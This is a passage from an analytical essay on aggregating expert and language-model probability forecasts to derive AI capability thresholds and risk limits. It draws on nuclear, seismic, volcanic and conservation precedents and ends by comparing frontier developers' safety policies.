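Apart from rounding, the last row is a single set of 1,000 futures, so every probability calculated from it is coherent. P(C) is 36.7% and P(U) is 12.7%. P(U|C) is 28.2%, which is the 103 futures with both C and U divided by all the futures with C.

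This conditional forecast is lower than the plain average of 34% because it gives more weight to experts who think a crossing is likely. Expert 2's forecast of 50% counts one fifth as much as Expert 3's, since Expert 2 gave C one fifth the probability that Expert 3 did. This weighting is reasonable because a crossing would be evidence that the experts who expected it understood the situation better.

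But the people who best understand epidemics may not be the people who best understand AI. A virologist who gives C a 1% chance would have almost no influence on the panel's P(U|C), even though epidemics are her area of expertise. A developer could instead ask AI forecasters for P(C) and biologists for the two conditional forecasts, and calculate the baseline from those. The three inputs can't conflict, because none of them is determined by the others. However, the resulting baseline may be one that nobody on the panel believes.

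Some analysts prefer geometric averages, which give less influence to one very high number. For each kind of future, the analyst multiplies the three experts' figures, takes the cube root, and rescales the results to total 1,000. The group's P(C) is then 28%, its conditional forecast 21.5% and its baseline 8.1%. These forecasts are also coherent, so analysts need some other reason to choose between a baseline of 8.1% and one of 12.7%.

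Averages can also become incoherent when experts skip questions, because the averages then cover different people. Predd and colleagues addressed this in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) with a method that keeps the simplicity of averaging but allows experts to be incoherent and to answer only the questions they feel comfortable with. A virologist with no opinion about when AI will reach a threshold could skip that question.

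### Breaking the question into parts

Nuclear engineers have combined experts' probabilities about rare disasters since the 1970s. One of their most influential studies was NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five power plants. Reviewers had criticized how an earlier draft used experts, so the commission adopted a more formal procedure.

The analysts first picked questions they couldn't settle with data and computer models, such as how a reactor's containment building would behave after the core melted. They trained the experts in giving probabilities and presented the available evidence. The experts then broke each question into parts that were easier to judge, studied them, and discussed their analyses. Interviewers met each expert separately to get their probabilities and wrote up the reasoning, which the experts then checked. Finally,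 the analysts averaged the answers with equal weights.

Breaking a question into parts prevents one kind of incoherence, because the analyst calculates the total from the parts and nobody gives a separate figure that could contradict it. If a reactor core melts once in 20,000 years of operation, and the containment fails early in 10% of those accidents, the combined probability is one in 200,000 per year. In the AI example, the analyst would ask only for P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C). Answers of 40%, 10% and 0.5% would give a baseline of 4.3%.

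However, this expert would have said 2% if asked directly, and the calculation hides the disagreement between the two totals. She might have left out a reason for optimism when thinking about the parts, or judged the total carelessly. It is better to ask for the total too and treat it as a second opinion.

Lindley and colleagues calculated how much precision is gained by reconciling a person's direct estimate with the one implied by her other answers. In their example, a person directly estimates a 70% chance of an energy crisis, but her answers to the component questions imply 65%. The reconciled figure is 67%. If the errors in her answers are independent, this figure is three times as precise as the original 70% (precision here means one divided by the variance of the error). If the errors are moderately correlated, because the same considerations influenced every answer, it is only 50%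 more precise.

Feedback has a similar limit. Showing experts the consequences of their answers catches misunderstandings, and checking a write-up catches the interviewer's mistakes. But experts who have all read the same evidence and heard each other's arguments may share errors. The procedure is also slow, because the experts need time between meetings to prepare their analyses.

### One earthquake expert and the mean

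Two seismic studies in the 1980s showed how much hazard estimates depend on the way analysts collect and combine expert opinions. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the industry-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains.

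In its 1997 review of guidelines that followed from the dispute, a National Research Council panel reports that the two studies ranked the sites in much the same order, but that Livermore's average hazard estimates were consistently higher, at some sites by orders of magnitude. Livermore's experts were also less certain. The panel explains that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest numbers dominate the average.

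Suppose four experts put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at one in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at one in 100. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 500, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for more than 99% of that mean. Similarly, in the earlier study of warning signs, one superforecaster accounted for nearly all of an average relative risk.

In the Livermore study, one of five experts on ground motion, identified as Expert 5, dominated the results. Analysts began publishing the results both with and without this expert's input. Critics of one set of federal design guidelines calculated that including Expert 5 raised the ground acceleration that buildings had to withstand by about 25 to 40%.

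Excluding Expert 5 for giving an extreme answer would have been hard to defend, since extreme answers can be right. In the invented example, if a regulator thinks the fifth expert has a one-in-five chance of being correct, then one in 500 is the right figure to use. It is useful to ask whether that expert's model deserves a fifth of the weight, but averaging the answers doesn't require anyone to do so.

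According to the National Research Council, researchers at Livermore later traced the disagreement to how the studies had elicited the experts' opinions. Adjusting for this reduced the differences between the average estimates to small factors. The committee that wrote the new guidelines, however, concluded that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged.

### The SSHAC procedure

That committee was the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up in 1993. Its guidelines, *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), came out in 1997. Their central idea is that experts should do more than defend their own opinions. They distinguish a proponent, who argues for a particular model, from an evaluator, who judges all the serious models, and an integrator, who combines them into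 one set of probabilities.

The procedure has four levels, which involve progressively more experts.

| Level | How the study works |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews the published evidence and makes its own assessment |
| 2 | The team also contacts experts who support competing models |
| 3 | The team brings those experts together in workshops |
| 4 | A facilitator elicits assessments from a panel of experts, each of whom acts as an evaluator |

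The NRC has since concentrated on Level 3. Its 2018 guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, sets out three workshops. The first identifies the important issues and the available data, the second compares alternative models, and the third gives the team feedback on its preliminary assessment. The first two belong to the evaluation stage, in which the team examines the models without yet choosing between them. In the integration stage, the team decides how much weight to give each model. A separate review panel follows the work throughout, so it can object before the team finishes.

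The team records its judgments in a logic tree. Each fork lists the possible answers to one question, with weights that add up to one. The weights at later forks are conditional on the answers at earlier ones, and the analyst multiplies the weights along a path to get the path's weight. The next table applies this to a virology threshold, including the possibility raised earlier that a model could pass the test without being a good laboratory teacher.

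| Path | Weight | Risk of an epidemic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI crosses the threshold (15%) and is a good teacher (20%) | 3% | 6% | 0.18% |
| AI crosses the threshold (15%) and is a poor teacher (80%) | 12% | 0.375% | 0.045% |
| AI doesn't cross the threshold (85%) | 85% | 0.1% | 0.085% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.31% |

The baseline is 0.31%. Dividing the first two paths' contribution, 0.225%, by their combined weight, 15%, gives a conditional forecast of 1.5%. All the probabilities come from the same tree, so they must be coherent. Seismologists usually use the forks for scientific doubts, such as whether a fault is active, and leave chance events to the calculation at the end of each path.

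A tree also shows which branches contribute most to the average. In an example from SSHAC, an event occurs either once in 100 years, with a weight of 0.4, or once in 1,000 years, with a weight of 0.6. The average rate is 0.0046 per year, and 87% of it comes from the first branch. The committee warns that an unlikely high value can dominate an average, so decision-makers should see the whole range. In the AI example, they would see that more than half of the total risk depends on the 3% path.

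The tree makes the team's final numbers coherent, but it doesn't test whether the experts' opinions are. Because the team chooses the weights, an expert with contradictory opinions can speak at every workshop without anyone noticing the contradictions. To check for them, a developer still has to collect each expert's answers separately and test them.

The most obvious objection to the full procedure is its cost. SSHAC wrote its advice mainly for sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more on a study. The National Research Council panel expected only the most critical facilities to use the most elaborate version, and thought simpler methods appropriate elsewhere. A million dollars would be excessive for a routine survey, but probably not for a decision about releasing a model that might help someone start an epidemic. A Level 1 or 2 study would cost far less, and its team could still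 use a logic tree.

The panel also doubted that experts can judge the views of a whole scientific community, as the original guidelines asked them to do. The newer guidance asks for the range of technically defensible interpretations, which a team can debate using evidence. The team still has to decide which interpretations are defensible. Seismologists can test models against thousands of recorded earthquakes, but in AI risk some experts would give a large weight to scenarios that others consider barely worth including.

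The choice of participants could therefore determine the result. In the 2023 study, the median forecast of catastrophe after a self-replication finding was 1% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants. If everyone gave their group's median, a panel with equal numbers of both would average 13%, and a panel with nine skeptics for every concerned participant would average 3.4%. SSHAC's separation of roles might help, because a concerned researcher serving as an evaluator would have to assess the skeptics' best arguments, and vice versa. But the two groups in the 2023 study still disagreed widely after eight weeks of debate.

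A powerful integrator could also impose a personal view. SSHAC says the integrator isn't a "super-expert" with the final say, and that equal weights should be suitable in most cases once the experts have properly evaluated each other's models. If equal weights would clearly misrepresent the state of knowledge, the integrator can depart from them but must explain why. The National Research Council panel was comfortable with using judgment at this stage and suggested it may be at least as valid as a formula.

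A more basic limitation is that the committee judged its method by whether different groups using it would get comparable results, and groups can agree and still be wrong. Comparability was a sensible goal after the Livermore and EPRI dispute, and regulators need numbers that don't change with every new study.

### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts' accuracy. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer about ten "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

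The analyst then calculates two scores. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated ranges were accurate. For example, if an expert's 90% ranges contain only four of ten true values, the chance of doing that badly by bad luck is about one in 7,000, so the calibration score is close to zero. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value with a wide enough range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

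Cooke's method could have dealt with Expert 5's extreme forecast without anyone having to decide whether it was too extreme. The forecast's influence would have depended on how well Expert 5 answered questions about recorded earthquakes. Researchers have tried the method widely, and one dataset covers 49 studies and 526 experts.

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions does not directly fix incoherence. If the analyst averages the experts' complete joint distributions using one set of weights, the result is coherent as long as each expert is. Choosing the best expert separately for each question can make the combined answers incoherent. In the panel of three, suppose Expert 3 is chosen for P(C), Expert 2 for P(U|C) and Expert 1 for the baseline, based on the seed questions. The combined answers are 50%, 50% and 2%, but the first two imply a baseline of at least 25%.

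The main burden is finding good seed questions and taking up a few hours of each expert's time. Critics have questioned whether the weights improve enough on a simple average to justify this effort, particularly with so few questions. Cooke replies that equal weights also reflect a judgment about the experts, which nobody has tested. The case for his method is strong when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones. They can't closely resemble questions about AI catastrophes, because every seed question has to be about something analysts can observe.

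Active Site's laboratory trial shows how much the choice of seed questions could matter. A seed question about how many novices would complete the tasks would favor the superforecasters, while one about how much AI would multiply the novices' success would favor the virologists. The second question seems more relevant to a threshold, but one trial is very little evidence for giving half a panel's forecasts no weight.

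Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for an AI survey, as long as the analyst also reports how much each expert affects the result. Averaging the joint distributions of the three panel members gives a conditional forecast of 28.2% and a baseline of 12.7%. Leaving out one expert at a time gives the following results.

| Expert left out | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30% | 50% | 18% |
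| Expert 2 | 50% | 26% | 16% |
| Expert 3 | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Without Expert 3, the baseline falls by about two thirds. Before relying on the 12.7%, a developer should find out what Expert 3 believes about the threshold that the others don't, and whether a test could settle the disagreement.

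## Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

A developer that trusts its conditional forecasts can use them to calculate where to set a tripwire. It chooses the highest yearly risk it will tolerate, estimates the risk at each capability level with and without safeguards, and sets the tripwire below the level where the risk exceeds that limit.

The forecasts that accompanied Active Site's laboratory trial are detailed enough to try deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit. The median forecast of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded to 0.7% at 25% and 1.3% at 50%. Suppose that a developer tolerates a total risk of 0.5%, that risk rises linearly between these points, and that safeguards remove two thirds of any risk above 0.3%, roughly as in the influenza scenario.

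| Novices who succeed with AI | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 0.5% | 0.37% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.43% |
| 33% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.63% |

Without safeguards, the risk reaches the limit when 15% of novices succeed, so the developer has to add safeguards before then. Safeguards raise this threshold to 33%. Past that point, the developer shouldn't release the model unless it finds stronger protections.

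Someone has to choose the risk limit, and other industries have done so explicitly. Murray and colleagues note that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Recent AI laws in California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but they set no maximum probability. Someone also has to divide the limit among developers. In the example, 0.3 percentage points of the 0.5% limit have nothing to do with AI's help to novices, which leaves 0.2 points for that help. If five developers each used all 0.2 points, the total risk could reach 1.3%.

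The developer also needs to interpret each forecast causally, as an estimate of how much danger its own release would add. The trial forecasts probably also reflect what a high success rate would imply about other developers' models, so they may overstate the effect of a single release.

### How a bad forecast moves the tripwire

Suppose the forecasters anchored on 0.3% and stated half of the increase they would otherwise have given. Without anchoring, they would have forecast a risk of 1.1% if 25% of novices succeed and 2.3% if half do. The risk would then reach the limit when 10% of novices succeed, and would be 0.7% when 15% succeed, which is when the developer adds safeguards. The coherence tests might not detect this, since anchored answers usually pass.

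Incoherent forecasts don't determine a single position for the tripwire. In an earlier example, the forecasters' conditional medians implied a baseline of about 0.35%, but their median baseline after the trial was only 0.2%. If one person held both views, the developer would have to choose which to trust. If it trusts the conditional forecasts, the tripwire stays at 15%. If it trusts the 0.2% and scales the conditional forecasts down to match, the risk doesn't reach 0.5% until 32.5% of novices succeed. The discrepancy of 0.15 percentage points therefore moves the tripwire about as far as the safeguards did.

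### Building the risk from its parts

In SaferAI's method, Murray and colleagues calculate the total risk instead of asking experts for it. They multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts estimate each quantity at several levels of benchmark performance. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of several steps, such as getting into a network and then installing malware, and experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one worked.

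A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, which avoids the incoherence that can result from taking the median for each quantity separately.

To get from a limit to a threshold, Murray and colleagues propose working out what share of the wider danger comes from the modeled attack and giving it the same share of the limit. For example, if ransomware against small companies accounts for a tenth of the damage covered by a $1 billion limit, its share is $100 million. The developer then calculates how much its safeguards must reduce the damage to stay under that figure, and measures whether they do.

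Multiplying averages gives too low an estimate if the quantities rise together. Suppose AI is equally likely to help criminals a great deal or barely at all. In the first case, 30 groups each make one attack and 30% succeed; in the second, 10 groups each make one attack and 10% succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 5, the average of 9 and 1. But multiplying the average number of groups, 20, by the average success rate, 20%, gives only 4. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link between the number of attackers and their success. They also think the method probably understates risks where a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and recommend modeling those risks separately.

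### From benchmark scores to probabilities

SaferAI first tried the elicitation on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy malware against a large company. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts then estimated the chance with AI for each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, assuming that task was the hardest one the AI could reliably solve. The next table gives the final answers of the five people who answered for all of the first four tasks. They had discussed each task in two separate groups.

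| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

For the fifth and hardest task, the experts' estimates ranged from about 40% to 65%. Group A thought an AI able to solve the harder tasks would make up for many criminals' lack of skill, while Group B thought real attacks were much messier than exercises.

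If a developer won't let the success rate pass 40%, Group A's averages put the AI over the limit at the second task (42%), under it at the third (39%) and over it again at the fourth (58%). Group B's answers don't put it over the limit at any of the four tasks. Group A's dip at the third task is a mistake, because an AI that can solve that task can supposedly solve the second as well, so it should be at least as useful to a criminal. One expert who lowered their estimate had found the third task tedious rather than creative, and seems to have judged how useful the task was instead of how useful an AI that could solve it would be.

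A steady rise in the experts' estimates doesn't prove that they thought carefully. They saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt tempted to raise their estimate each time. Shuffling the tasks would show how much of the rise came from the order.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one of them, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies, nine experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which meant up to 50 sets of estimates per person. The total risk implied by their answers rose steadily with capability, although one expert gave the same answer at every level for one quantity, and another gave a figure only a third of the baseline. Pooling the experts' answers smoothed out slips that would have affected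 a threshold based on one expert's estimates.

The panel disagreed far more about counts, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement about counts grew with the AI's capability. Thresholds usually concern AI more capable than today's, so they tend to fall where the estimates are least reliable. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

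### A limit for bioterrorism

A developer could also start from Righetti's estimates of the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The next table shows his estimates and those of his reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Before crossing | After crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

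In the model, the number of people who could engineer a virus without being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people aren't laboratory biologists, and Righetti thinks laboratory biologists are several times as likely to try as the others. A developer that looked only at the number of capable people would therefore overestimate the increase in risk.

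Righetti's threshold is the point at which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesize a virus. If the limit were 0.5% for this danger alone, that threshold would be too high, because Righetti's and the reviewers' central estimates of the risk both exceed 0.5% by then. If the risk rises in a straight line up to the threshold, it reaches 0.5% at an increase of about 4 percentage points by Righetti's estimates and 8 by the reviewers'. Only about 1% of graduates could synthesize a virus without AI, so a trial would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point increase. Active Site's trial had about 77 in each group.

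The wide ranges are a bigger problem. A cautious developer might want to be 95% sure that the risk was below 0.5%. But the ranges before the crossing already extend to 1% and 1.4%, so no threshold would satisfy this rule. The developer would have to accept a central estimate or set a limit on the risk that AI adds. The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is also weaker support than it looks, because they were reviewing his report and his numbers may have anchored theirs.

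### A dollar limit for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to derive common thresholds from expected harm. For cyberattacks, its reference point is $1 billion a year in harm added by AI. The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Safeguards would therefore have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

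Both figures depend on the authors' own guesses and on an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, though the true cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 1.5% is therefore only illustrative, but the conclusion that unrestricted access exceeds the limit is fairly robust to that uncertainty, because the added harm would be nearly $14 billion even if cybercrime cost $100 billion. The paper also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders at all, though its authors calculate that the total would stay far above $1 billion even if defenders neutralized the most common attacks.

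The proposed tripwire applies as soon as a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model had done before 2026. It doesn't come from this calculation, and according to the paper, it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The paper presents it as the lowest of several levels, with higher ones for finding vulnerabilities alone and for breaking into well-defended targets.

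To guard against a fluke, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the interval it uses, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so the requirement adds no protection. The chance of triggering the rule therefore rises with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The paper does require the number of attempts and the computing budget to be fixed in advance.

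For biology, they decline to give a number because there is too little evidence. This seems more useful than a precise threshold based on guesses, because researchers can see what to measure next.

### Language models as the experts

Like SaferAI, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play the experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, they gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, had them estimate quantities separately, and showed them a summary before a second round. In a test with known answers, single-round panels predicted how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the other agents' results. The two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other results was off by 12 to 20.

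This shows that the models can use evidence about AI performance, although the true value fell within the simulated experts' own ranges only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The result is weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody can supply a table of similar results for those.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's malware pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The agreement with Group A isn't much reassurance, because the other group may be right. The simulated experts' estimates rose with every harder task, but they could see their previous answers, which made it easy to be consistent. In SaferAI's own simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some estimates fell when the AI being considered became more capable.

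The models' estimates differed most for counts. The ransomware scenario starts with 10 criminal groups each making 200 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. Multiplying each panel's median number of groups by its median number of attempts per group gives these totals for the most capable AI.

| Panel | Groups | Attempts per group | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
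| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

A developer using Opus would conclude that attacks rise nearly 80-fold, while one using GPT-5.1 would expect a fourfold rise. Their tripwires would be far apart even before considering whether the attacks succeed. Adding more simulated experts wouldn't close this gap, because after discussion the choice of model made a difference of 4.4 percentage points per task, compared with 0.5 for the experts' professional background.

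Four of the five simulated experts in each panel misread a question about a conditional quantity. The question was meant to be about the amount a victim pays *if* they pay a ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average, but these experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims. This is like giving the probability of "C and U" when asked for P(U|C). In the Opus panel, the one member who had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others were lower. Clearer wording fixed the problem in both panels. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning.

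### Whether model forecasters are coherent

Developers who use models this way need to know whether the models' probabilities are coherent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes these models as typically incoherent, because people query them about each event separately. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), separate components of a system gave probabilities for outcomes of which exactly one had to occur, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 71% in an example about the World Health Organization's emergency declarations and to 134% in one about the party of New York's next governor.

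In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models' probability estimates follow the law of total probability. Each question gave the model records, such as a machine's inspection log, from which to infer a hidden cause. In separate queries, the model estimated the probability of an outcome, the probability of each possible cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. Under the law, the last two kinds of estimate can be combined into a second estimate of the outcome's probability.

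The two estimates differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, 0.37 in log-odds. All seven models did well when the question was a plain calculation. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and the outcome depended on several linked claims, which is closer to what a threshold forecast involves. Models that reasoned longer weren't more coherent.

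Potash found a clear link between coherence and accuracy, which the older human experiments did not. For every model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated estimates went with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth. The gap is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show which estimate to keep. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's calculated estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while Haiku's and DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct estimates tended to be better. A developer would have to find out which estimate is usually more accurate for each model before correcting its answers.

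Potash used only outcomes and causes with true probabilities between 10% and 90%, so we don't know whether the results carry over to rare harms. If Haiku's average gap did carry over, its direct and calculated estimates of a small risk would differ by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing the forecasts in the outbreak example by 1.4 would move the tripwire from 15% to about 26%. Training might help, since it made models more coherent in several studies reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). A developer should then check that accuracy improved too, because a model's forecasts can become more coherent and still be wrong.

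### When false alarms and misses have known costs

Other fields often choose a threshold by comparing the cost of acting needlessly with the cost of failing to act. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p, it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L. In 2007, the volcanologist Warner Marzocchi and the risk analyst Gordon Woo applied this rule to evacuations. If an evacuation costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent in an eruption, the authorities should evacuate once an eruption is more than 5% likely.

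The same rule can produce a risk limit for AI. Righetti values 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion and assumes that an epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people, which puts the loss at about $21 trillion. If holding back a model for a year cost $20 billion, the developer should hold it back when releasing it would add more than about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of such an epidemic. But people disagree about both costs, and someone who gives weight to human extinction would choose a much lower limit.

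In a 2004 conservation study, Scott Field and colleagues showed that managers of a valuable koala population could lose more than $5 million if they waited for a decline to be significant at the usual 5% level before responding. That standard keeps false alarms rare but doesn't limit the chance of missing a real decline. A tripwire that required a statistically significant result from Active Site's trial would have had the same fault, because the trial was unlikely to detect even a doubling of the odds of success.

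#### Graded bands

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses several thresholds instead of relying on one. Since 2000 it has sorted problems at reactors into four color-coded categories, according to how much they raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Color | Added yearly chance of core damage | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Routine inspection |
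| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Additional inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Broader inspection |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Extensive inspection, possibly orders to the plant |

The commission also assigns colors to routine indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns. It based the first threshold for these mostly on the industry's normal range of performance, and used risk models for the more serious thresholds. An AI developer could similarly run more tests, which are inexpensive, when a result falls outside the usual range for earlier models. Only the expensive responses would then depend on a disputed estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

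At Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area next to Naples, volcanologists took part in several years of elicitation to choose signals to monitor, such as earthquakes and rising ground, and to set a lower and an upper value for each. A signal is normal below the lower value, abnormal above the upper value, and partly abnormal in between. If the values were 5 and 15 earthquakes a day, for example, ten would count as half abnormal. The signals feed into a chain of conditional probabilities, from unrest to moving magma to eruption. Because the scale is gradual, one extra earthquake can't change the forecast abruptly. The drawback for AI is that a sliding scale gives a developer more room to argue about whether it has to act.

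The nuclear comparison is weakest on numerical risk estimates. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails and have decades of data on pumps and valves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings where nobody can list the failures in advance. Even the nuclear bands missed a serious problem at a plant the commission had considered a good performer. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin liner.

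#### Margins for delay

Italy's plan for Campi Flegrei allows 72 hours to evacuate about half a million people, including 12 hours in reserve. The authorities therefore have to act at least three days before an eruption, when the signs are weaker and a false alarm is more likely. During the unrest of 1983 and 1984, about 40,000 people had to leave the town of Pozzuoli, but no eruption followed.

For AI, the delay includes the time between tests, the time to analyze results and the time to build safeguards. Suppose these add up to six months and novices' success rate with AI rises by one percentage point a month. The 15% tripwire in the outbreak example would then have to drop to 9%. At two points a month it would have to drop to 3%, which is below the roughly 5% success rate of novices in Active Site's trial, with or without AI. In that case no trial result could serve as a tripwire, and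 the developer would need the safeguards ready from the start.

Acting late can also make the response useless. Surveys had shown the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, declining for more than a decade, but no agreed trigger obliged anyone to act. The government approved a captive-breeding attempt in mid-2009, but the team that arrived in August caught none, and nobody has detected one since that month. Some conservation biologists now argue that managers should agree on both the trigger and the action before monitoring begins. The closest parallel in AI is publishing a model's weights, since no later safeguard can recall the copies.

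#### Who may override

A fixed response will sometimes be wrong, so these systems allow exceptions but control who makes them. A nuclear plant's owner can contest a color rating before it becomes final, but the commission decides. Commission staff who want to depart from the standard response need written approval from one of the agency's most senior officials. At Campi Flegrei, scientists estimate the danger and civil authorities order the evacuation, so the scientists don't also have to weigh the consequences of evacuating a city.

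An AI developer often sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what to do about the result. It also loses money on every false alarm, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss. In the example above, society should hold the model back once it adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the developer counted only its own losses, and an epidemic would cost it $1 trillion, under the same formula it could wait until the added risk was 2 percentage points, 20 times as high. Even with perfect forecasts, the threshold depends on whose losses must be counted by whoever can override it.

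## How frontier safety policies use thresholds

The companies that build the most capable models set thresholds by describing something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and they promise a response if it can. They don't derive these thresholds from a risk limit. METR first proposed policies of this kind, and in 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the reasoning in an essay on "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model gains a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it must delay release or development if they aren't ready. One of his examples was a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

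People who disagree about P(C) can support the same if-then commitment. Someone who doubts that AI will ever teach novices to build weapons gives up little by promising safeguards in case it does, and someone who expects it next year gets the safeguards. But both have to agree that P(U|C), the risk once a model has the ability, would be high enough to justify the safeguards.

### Four developers' thresholds

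The table compares the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and, for contrast, the framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025.

| Developer | What the thresholds measure | What happens on crossing | Stated limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; enough access and autonomy to make sabotage plausible; automation of AI research | Stronger safeguards, security or monitoring, with a promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | None; developers should make a "strong argument" for safety |
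| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | None; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Tighter security, and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before release | None |
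| xAI | How often a model answers forbidden requests, and how often it lies in a test of honesty | Deployment only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 and lies in fewer than half of cases | Limits on behavior, but none on the probability of harm |

xAI's numbers are the easiest to check, but they measure safeguards rather than capability. A model that could design a new pathogen would pass if it refused 96% of forbidden requests. A model that knew no biology would fail if it tried to answer them all.

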